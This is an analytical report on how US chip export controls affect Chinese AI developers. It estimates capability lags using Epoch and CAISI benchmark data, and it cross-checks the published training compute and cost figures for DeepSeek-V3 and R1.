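# Measuring whether compute-constrained AI developers close capability gaps through efficiency

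## Background: export controls, training compute and the fourfold claim of 2024

In July 2024 Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, estimated that China's best AI developers needed about four times as much computing power as the world's best to get the same result. He gave the estimate in an interview with Waves, a sub-brand of the Chinese outlet 36Kr. ChinaTalk published an annotated English translation of the interview, *Deepseek*.

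US export controls limit the AI chips that Chinese developers can buy. Those developers say that better model design, training and use of data make up for much of the shortfall. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan described a Chinese AI industry that concentrates on model efficiency partly because it has difficulty getting large-scale computing power, or compute. Outsiders need a starting value to check whether such efforts succeed, and Liang gave one.

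He thought China's best developers trailed by a factor of two in "model structure and training dynamics", meaning the design of the model and the way its training proceeds. They might trail by another factor of two in data efficiency, which is how much a model learns from each piece of text. If a frontier developer (one making the world's most capable models) needs 100 units of compute to reach some level of ability, a developer with weaker design and training would need 200. Needing twice as much text as well would double that to 400.

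Multiplying the two gaps is valid only if they are independent. A better design may also help a model learn more from the same text, in which case the product counts part of the advantage twice and the true total is below four.

Liang gave no data or method, named no benchmark or pair of models, and hedged both factors with "might" or "may". Both factors are a round two, so they look like an expert's rule of thumb. He was comparing China's best with the best anywhere, so the figure does not measure DeepSeek against OpenAI or any other named rival. The figure is unflattering to Chinese developers, but it suited DeepSeek, whose selling point was that it worked on model design while most of its Chinese competitors copied Llama, Meta's free model family. Liang said DeepSeek aimed to keep closing these gaps.

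Later in the interview he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The bans limit how much compute a developer can get, while the efficiency gap determines how much capability it gets out of that compute. A developer can therefore narrow the efficiency gap even as its access to compute gets worse.

### What training a language model involves

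A large language model is a program that continues text. It consists mostly of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that together determine its output for a given input. These numbers start out random. During training, the program predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the right continuation more likely. It repeats this over an enormous body of web pages, books, papers and computer code, and increasingly over text written by other models.

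Software first splits the text into tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Developers measure training sets in tokens, and a large model's training set today contains trillions of them.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A large training run now needs more than 10^24 FLOP. Writers often confuse this total with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Outsiders usually estimate the total from the sizes of the model and the training set, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Training a given model on twice as many tokens takes about twice the FLOP, which is why Liang could speak of twice the data and twice the computing power together.

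In the simplest design, every token passes through every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model instead splits much of the network into many blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. A model with 200 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for any one token, needs about as much computation per token as an ordinary 20-billion-parameter model, although it can store far more. DeepSeek built its V2 model of May 2024 this way. The total parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model is therefore a poor guide to its training compute, which depends on the active parameters. The design falls under the first of Liang's two gaps because it changes the number of operations per token but not the training text.

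Training has two phases. The first, pre-training, is the long pass over general text described above, which produces a model that can continue almost any document but makes a poor assistant. In the second, post-training, developers show the model example answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, people or programs score the attempts, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025, get much of their ability from long reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check.

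Liang made his estimate before either DeepSeek or OpenAI had released a reasoning model. He did not say which phase of training he meant, but needing twice the training data for the same result most naturally refers to pre-training. "Data efficiency" has a less obvious meaning in post-training, where the model generates much of its own material. A comparison made in 2026 has to include post-training, which Liang's two factors may not have covered.

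### The chip controls from 2022 to late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department branch that licenses exports, first restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. Those rules and an update a year later covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Before the controls, Chinese firms could buy the A100 freely, and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that Liang ran and that funded DeepSeek, had 10,000 of them.

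The 2022 rule limited interconnect speed, the rate at which chips pass data to one another, to 600 gigabytes per second. This rate matters because developers train large models across thousands of chips. Nvidia responded with two chip versions for the Chinese market, the A800 at 400 gigabytes per second and the H800 at 300. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* calls them "legal circumvention". Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day". BIS took a year to act, restricting both chips in October 2023, according to a timeline by Caixin Global (2025).

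The export controls had a delayed effect, and DeepSeek trained its best-known models during that delay. The company reportedly trained its May 2024 model on A100s stockpiled before the first rule, and it trained R1 on H800s, which could be legally exported to China until October 2023 (CSIS, 2025).

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was slower still. The Trump administration blocked it in April 2025, then promised licences three months later. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* links the reversal to the tariff dispute of the time. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best chip, in return for a 25% payment to the US government. His administration then collected the payment as an import tariff. Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*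 (2026) questions whether the law allows this arrangement.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026 and replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and weaker chips. Exporters must show that American customers will not wait longer as a result, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received. The presumption of denial remains for chips faster than the H200.

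Few H200s reached Chinese buyers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese firms to buy them, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had delivered none because the buyers pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to Reuters reporting relayed in Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, also citing Reuters, reports that by November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese import approval. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping the chips.

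Most of the compute for training the best Chinese models came from chips abroad. BIS had long advised that renting out computing power was a service and fell outside its rules, so a Chinese developer could use chips in Malaysia that it could not import. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, practitioners told Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*) that chips from Huawei, the main domestic supplier, were about two generations behind the leading ones. They also said that training frontier models still relied largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class hardware, which is newer than the H200, accessed through partners abroad. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research institute Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

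A second rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to close that route. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The threshold equals roughly 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is a small cluster compared with the 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer once bought. Chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences. Operators that already rent more than the threshold to Chinese clients have until February 2027 to get a licence or drop those clients.

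It is uncertain how much compute this will take away. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimates that compute rented abroad makes up 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another 22%, according to *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Mint. Much depends on enforcement, because the rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, and firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance run these alongside model training. There are early signs of an effect. Press reports collected in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* say that Z.ai has not released a model planned for November and that Moonshot has walked away from a $150 million data-centre lease in Indonesia. After only a few weeks, it is too early to tell whether either would have happened anyway.

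ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's access at about an eighth of the world's AI compute, rented chips included. If Liang's fourfold gap still held, that eighth would achieve what a thirty-second achieves in the hands of frontier developers. With both gaps closed it would count in full. (Much of this compute serves users and trains nothing, so neither fraction describes what is available for building models.)

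Estimates of the chip stock are too imprecise to test the claim, however, so a usable test has to start from individual models. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The top of that range is more than five times the bottom, a wider spread than the fourfold gap. If a developer had more chips than outsiders assumed, some of its apparent efficiency was hidden compute.

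### The constrained developers

Six Chinese developers supply most of the models that such a test can draw on.

- DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of High-Flyer. It launched its V4 model in April 2026, and in June Liang led a funding round of 50 billion yuan in which the Chinese government took part, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026).
- Moonshot AI is a start-up that makes the Kimi chatbot and the models behind it.
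- Alibaba's Qwen team works inside an e-commerce and cloud group, on chips that also have to serve the group's other businesses.
- Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, develops the GLM models; GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026.
- MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, builds language models as well as models for video and speech.
- Xiaomi, better known for phones and electric cars, develops the MiMo models.

All six have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Outsiders can count those parameters and run the models on any benchmark, but for training-set sizes and chip hours they depend on what the developer publishes. The leading American developers keep the weights of their best models private and disclose little about size or training data, so fewer figures are available for the models that set the standard. Is this information enough to show whether the two twofold gaps of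 July 2024 have shrunk?

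## The capability gap: how far behind, and on which scale

An outsider testing whether efficiency makes up for missing chips has to know how good the resulting models are. The usual measure is capability lag, meaning how long ago the frontier reached the capability a constrained developer has now. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026. If it performs as well as an American model released in February, and no earlier American model was as good, its lag is about five months.

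This is a backward-looking gap. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) distinguishes it from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the laggard will need to reach today's frontier. Both divide the same difference in score by a rate of improvement, using the frontier's rate for the backward gap and the laggard's for the forward gap. Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, Kimi K3 scored 157.3, and the best model available on its launch day scored 162.5. The frontier gains about 14 points a year, so the backward gap was 4.4 months. The best Chinese score rose by about 12 points a year between DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3, which gives a forward gap of 5.2 months. If a developer improves more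 slowly than the frontier, its forward gap is longer than its backward one.

Frontier scores rise in jumps, so a lagging model's score rarely matches a frontier model's exactly. No frontier model scored 157.3, but GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2) came out on 5 February 2026 and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6) on 5 March. Counting from the weaker model overstates the lag at 5.3 months, and counting from the stronger understates it at 4.4. Another method is to draw a straight line through the frontier models' scores and find the date when it reaches 157.3. Epoch AI's line reaches that score around 10 February, which gives a lag of 5.1 months. scaling01 prefers this method but concedes that it would also smooth over a real break in the trend.

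A lag in months does not measure how much more capable the frontier models are. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi writes that the lag is fewer months than it used to be, "but the months are denser now". Epoch AI calculates that non-reasoning models at the frontier gained 6 ECI points a year, while the reasoning models that began to appear in September 2024 gained 14. A seven-month lag therefore used to equal 3.5 points and now equals about 8, so a developer that has stayed seven months behind throughout has fallen further behind in capability.

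### Item response theory and CAISI's scale

Benchmark results do not directly give one capability score per model, because models are tested on different benchmarks of varying difficulty. Item response theory, which psychometricians developed for human exams, addresses this by estimating each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. The US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), applies it with models as students and benchmark tasks as questions.

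For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used the simplest version, the one-parameter logistic model. Each AI model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

When a model's capability θ equals a task's difficulty δ, the model succeeds half the time. Its odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures, are e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their capabilities.

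CAISI estimates θ and δ from a table of which model solved which task, covering 35 models and 16 benchmarks. Its software searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit those results. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. CAISI reports capability on a scale like chess Elo ratings. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so 200 points multiplies them by the square root of ten, or 3.2, which CAISI rounds to three.

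On this scale Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has 999 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800, so Opus 4.6's odds of solving any given task are about 3.1 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task 50% of the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it 76% of the time. If V4 Pro solves a harder task 10% of the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it 26% of the time, and if V4 Pro solves an easier one 95% of the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it 98% of the time. The same 199-point difference therefore produces a gap of 26, 16 or 3 percentage points, depending on how hard the task is.

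Press reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is hard to interpret for this reason. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that Chinese models' shortfall on the LiveBench benchmark fell from 15% to 3% during 2026. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on it, and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. That lead is also small when expressed in odds, about 1.2 to 1, so the disagreement with CAISI comes from the choice of tests rather than the scale. A percentage of an Elo-like rating means even less. The machine-generated digest of Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives an American lead of 2.7% on a leaderboard where the top model had 1,503 points. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink that lead to 1.6% without changing any predictions.

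CAISI's method also has weaknesses. It gives each model a single score, which assumes that what is hard for one model is hard for all. DeepSeek V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on high-school competition mathematics but does clearly worse at hacking, so its 800 points are an average that depends on how the domains are weighted. CAISI gives equal weight to its five domains, which are cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

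The 199-point difference also can't be recomputed from the percentages that CAISI published. Opus 4.6's odds of solving a task are at most about twice the other model's on any single benchmark, which is less than that difference implies. Benchmarks mix easy tasks that both models solve with hard tasks that neither solves, and this pulls the overall odds ratio towards one. We would need the task-by-task results to tell whether this explains the whole discrepancy.

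### How the Epoch Capabilities Index differs

ECI also comes from item response theory, but it works with whole benchmark scores and gives each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty. A model with capability C should score σ(α(C − D)) on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α. Difficulty is the capability at which a model scores 50%, and the slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point.

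Suppose two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 150, but one has a slope of 0.1 and the other has a slope of 0.4 (invented values). A model at 150 scores 50% on each. A model at 155 scores 62% on the first and 88% on the second. The steep benchmark separates similar models well, and a fit that includes slopes takes this into account. CAISI's version assumes all tasks are equally steep.

A five-point gain in ECI raises the odds of a correct answer more on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Other models' scores shift whenever new results come in. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 144.6 in an earlier Epoch AI edition and 146.5 in September 2026. At 14 points a year, that revision equals about a month and a half of lag. The uncertainty about a single model's score is larger. Kimi K3's 90% interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which puts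 it three to seven months behind the frontier line.

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, calculates its Intelligence Index more simply, as an average with hand-set weights. scaling01 points out that agentic tasks (multi-step work with software tools) and short coding problems make up 58% of the weight, and regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness. ECI avoids hand-set weights, but people still choose which benchmarks to include.

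### Estimates from 2023 to late 2026

Every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found, using scores up to December 2025, that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

In a later comparison by Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months and 8 ECI points since January 2026. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, but the comparison excludes Chinese models that are available only as a service, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

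The average gap of 8 points and the average lag of four months do not fit together well. At 14 points a year, the frontier needs about seven months to gain 8 points. Epoch AI likens the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. A four-month lag makes sense if the frontier moved unusually fast in early 2026, or if the lag is counted from the first closed model to score higher than the open one, which gives the shortest possible lag. Comparing the four-month figure with the older seven-month average should not be taken to show that the gap nearly halved.

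CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance and cost. That December, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model at its release but did not estimate its lag in months. The model solved 40% of the hacking tasks in the Cybench benchmark, compared with 74% for GPT-5, but slightly outscored GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests.

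In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by about eight months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found that the model's overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months before it. On cyber tasks alone, GLM-5.2 performed at the level of Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months.

The table compares CAISI's results with lags calculated from the scores and release dates in Epoch AI's September data. The two ends of each range are the Chinese model's lags behind the frontier models that scored just above and just below it.

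| Model | Released | ECI | Lag on ECI (months) | CAISI's finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | 5.0–6.4 | none |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 149.2 | 8.5–10.4 | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 152.0 | 6.9–8.3 | about 6 months |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4–5.3 | cyber only, no lag in months |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 August 2026 | 156.4 | 4.9–5.8 | none |
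| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August update | 13 August 2026 | 155.2 | 6.2–8.0 | none |

In the same week of April, Moonshot was about three months closer to the frontier than DeepSeek. China's gap is therefore different from DeepSeek's, though a headline about one developer's model is often taken to describe both.

Estimates of the gap vary most for Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its first place in a ranking for front-end coding (building web pages). That ranking is based on people's preferences, and Kimi K3 had 1,679 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. But on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored about 39%, while some American models scored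 close to 90%.

Lags measured on broader indices fall in between. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 puts Kimi K3's lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months, or 2.9 months if measured between trend lines. Using a preliminary ECI score of 155.5, scaling01 calculated a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 between trend lines. Epoch AI's September score is almost two points higher but still lies between those of the same two frontier models, so the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months doesn't change. thezvi guessed six months, and at least four, because Kimi K3 probably does better on benchmarks than in practical use.

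Government testers have so far examined only Kimi K3's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. On ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. Its overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone. Kimi K3 was clearly behind in this domain, although an index made up largely of agentic and coding tasks put it within two months of the frontier.

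### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight

DeepSeek's own published results indicated that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI's scores, in percent, show where the six-month difference between the two estimates comes from.

| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
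|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking | 32 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench | software, non-public | 44 | 60 | 41 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | abstract puzzles | 46 | 63 | – |
| SWE-Bench Verified | software | 74 | 79 | 73 |
| FrontierScience | science | 74 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | science | 90 | 91 | 87 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | mathematics | 97 | 92 | 90 |
| PUMaC 2024 | mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 |
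| SMT 2025 | mathematics | 96 | 94 | 92 |

On the last six benchmarks, V4 Pro matches Opus 4.6, beats it or trails it by at most five points, much as DeepSeek claimed. It trails by 14 to 17 points on the first three, which DeepSeek's report did not feature. CAISI's measurements therefore agree with DeepSeek's where both cover the same subjects. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond result to check its own set-up.

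Selection has this effect even if every score is reported honestly. All the models score 90% or more on the three mathematics tests, so those tests can no longer show who is ahead. A developer that reports mostly such tests will look close to the frontier, regardless of how its model does on others. The mix of benchmarks in Moonshot's launch results also made Kimi K3 look stronger than it is. Of the 35 benchmarks, scaling01 counted 24 on vision and agentic work, none on cyber, biology or chemistry, and no serious mathematics.

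Contamination is a different problem. It occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training text, so that the model partly remembers the answers. A held-out test, whose questions the tester never publishes, guards against this. PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, is one such test. (ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set is nearly another, though a few outside parties may have seen its tasks.)

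V4 Pro does worse against Opus 4.6 on these two tests than on most public ones. This is weaker evidence of contamination than it looks, because V4 Pro also does badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model from OpenAI, also has nearly the same profile as V4 Pro, scoring 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench. If a drop between those two tests proved contamination, it would prove it for GPT-5.4 mini too. A simpler explanation is that PortBench is harder and that both models are weaker than Opus 4.6 at hard tasks.

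GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, neither of which was much more than two months old. It scored 42% on PortBench, and CAISI judged it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6.

CAISI's evaluation is open to objection. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also includes BIS, the bureau that writes the chip controls, so a finding that Chinese models lag is convenient for the department. CAISI weights each domain equally, so hacking and abstract puzzles make up two fifths of the total, yet V4 Pro's position in each is based on a single benchmark. For hacking, CAISI ran only some of the tasks and estimated V4 Pro's results on the rest. Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench. CAISI also ran all models in the same basic agent software with the same token budget, which makes the comparison fair but may lower the score of a model whose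 developer tuned it for different software or longer reasoning.

CAISI replies that it committed to its suite before seeing any results. That answers the charge that it picked tests because DeepSeek failed them, but a suite chosen in advance can still be lopsided. By July, CAISI had also dropped the abstract-reasoning domain and added ExploitBench, so the fall in the estimated gap from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2 may partly reflect the change in tests.

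ECI provides better support for the eight-month lag, since it puts V4 Pro 8.5 to 10.4 months behind. The benchmarks that scaling01 used to compute Kimi K3's ECI score include no hacking test, so the long lag does not seem to depend on CAISI's interest in cyber. The two suites share some questions, including GPQA-Diamond, so they are not fully independent. On this evidence, V4 Pro was at least eight months behind in general capability and about two months behind in the subjects its developer chose to report.

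How a tester runs a model can also change the result. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. Such a difference matters a great deal near the top of a test, where a drop from 98% to 93% cuts the odds of a correct answer from 49:1 to about 13:1, a larger factor than the one between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's report and 24% in the joint assessment with AISI two weeks later.

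### Release dates and withheld models

All these lags run from one release date to another, but developers finish models before they release them. If an American developer holds a finished model back for three months and a Chinese developer holds one back for one month, the lag between the finished models is two months longer than the lag between the releases.

Part of this delay is known for one important model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic's employees could use it from 24 February 2026, scaling01 notes, but the company didn't launch it until 7 April, and then only within its restricted Glasswing project. Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 takes to be a smaller relative of Mythos, reached the public on 9 June. More thorough safety testing by American developers might add another month, in scaling01's estimate. Correcting for release delays probably lengthens the lag, but outsiders can't say by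 how much because Chinese developers' delays are unknown.

The forward-looking gap depends directly on withheld models, while the backward-looking gap depends on them less. Kimi K3 matches models from February and March 2026, and any stronger models Anthropic was withholding do not change those dates. For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score 161 on ECI and that Chinese models would reach that level around March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months. scaling01's trend lines gave a backward-looking gap of six months. These forecasts assume that progress continues at past rates, and the controls on rented chips that took effect in November could slow Chinese developers.

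The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. In July, Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index. By mid-September it was ninth, after new releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The lag of a country's best model grows by a month every month until a better one replaces it. Kimi K3 trailed by about five months at launch and would have trailed by about seven in mid-September if no stronger Chinese model had replaced it. Estimates made on the day of a Chinese release therefore measure the gap at its smallest.

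The evidence that the gap is narrowing is mixed. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro perform like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* dates the six-to-ten-month range to the start of 2025, which would mean the gap narrowed more slowly. Late in 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put China's best models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests, close to Epoch AI's average since 2023. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that the gap could reach nine months, citing export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology and a crackdown on distillation (training on a rival model's outputs).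 Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, while talk of China catching up has continued.

Two developers can both lag by six or seven months and differ greatly in efficiency, because one may have too little compute while the other uses its compute poorly.

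## What published training compute figures count

Telling these two cases apart requires knowing how much compute was used to train each model. Developers rarely publish that number, but many publish the sizes of the model and the training set, and a few publish how long their chips ran. DeepSeek published both the sizes and the chip time for its V3 model of December 2024, so outsiders can estimate its training compute in two ways and compare the results.

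### Two ways to estimate training compute

The first method counts operations. To process a token, a model multiplies numbers by its active parameters and adds up the results, so each active parameter costs two operations. This is the forward pass, which produces the prediction. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much. That makes six operations per active parameter per token:

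training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula 6ND, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using V3's total of 671 billion parameters by mistake would give a figure 18 times as large.

The second method starts from the chips:

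training compute ≈ chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second a chip could perform if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the share of peak speed the chip achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips wait for memory and for each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the institute fills in its database of models, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. Epoch AI prefers the first method where it has the data, because utilisation is usually a guess.

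V3's pre-training took 2.664 million H800 chip-hours, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds. An H800 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 30–50% utilisation, the second method gives 2.8 to 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a range that includes the first method's answer.

### Cross-checking DeepSeek-V3

A sharper test is to divide the first method's total by the chip-seconds. This implies that each chip averaged 343 trillion operations per second, or 35% of its 16-bit peak.

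The chip is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which stores each number less precisely, so the same speed is only 17% of the 8-bit peak. DeepSeek did part of its arithmetic in 8-bit and part in higher precision, which puts the true ceiling somewhere between the two. This matters to anyone who has only the chip-hours. Assuming 40% of the 8-bit peak would have given 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP for V3, more than double the right answer. (Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.)

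A speed of 35% of peak is ordinary, so the published hours are credible. If DeepSeek had needed three times as many hours for these tokens, its chips would have run at 12% of peak, which is very poor for a large run.

DeepSeek's engineers later published more detailed measurements in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days and 2.67 million chip-hours, which matches the technical report. The paper gives a speed of 385 trillion operations per second per chip, or 39% of the 16-bit peak. This is higher than the 343 trillion calculated from 6ND because it includes some operations that 6ND leaves out.

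*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.788 million GPU hours with the 30.84 million H100 hours Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, and mentions that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers. Meta trained its model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 341 trillion operations per second per GPU. The H100 has the same peak speed as DeepSeek's H800, so DeepSeek's figures don't imply that it ran its chips faster than Meta did. V3 needed about an eleventh of the hours because it has about an eleventh as many active parameters.

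The check tests only the ratio of operations to hours, so the implied speed would be the same if DeepSeek had used twice the tokens and twice the hours. The token count therefore depends on DeepSeek's own report. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million hours for V3, using a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter instead of the reported count. This shows that DeepSeek's token count is unremarkable for a model of this size, but it can't confirm that the count is correct.

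### What the $5.576 million covers

The best-known figure about V3 is its training cost of $5.576 million, which DeepSeek calculated by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pre-training accounts for $5.328 million of this, context extension (the stage that trains the model to handle longer documents) for $0.238 million, and post-training for $0.01 million.

The technical report says that the sum excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one component to measure its effect.) The price is a notional rent, so it excludes salaries and isn't what DeepSeek paid for its chips. The cost table lists 5,000 chip-hours for post-training, but DeepSeek used one of its R1-series reasoning models at that stage, and the table has no line for training that model.

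DeepSeek later calculated R1's training cost in the same way. Its paper on R1, which *Nature* published in September 2025, reports about 147,000 H800 GPU hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. This covers only turning V3's base model into a reasoning model, mainly through reinforcement learning. Including the base model brings the total closer to $6 million by DeepSeek's own accounting.

At the speed of V3's pre-training, R1's 147,000 hours would yield 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 5% of V3's total. The true figure is probably lower, because the model spends much of reinforcement learning generating attempts, and Zhao and colleagues explain that chips generating text one token at a time mostly wait for memory. Epoch AI lists R1 at 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, 6 × 10^23 more than V3's 3.4 × 10^24. R1's hours would yield about that much only at the full 16-bit peak, which no training run reaches, so the R1 estimate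 is probably too high.

MiniMax has published a similar figure. Reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1 took three weeks on 512 H800s and cost $0.53 million, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments that tabulates such disclosures. Both models date from 2025, and developers may well spend much more on this stage now.

### What developers disclose

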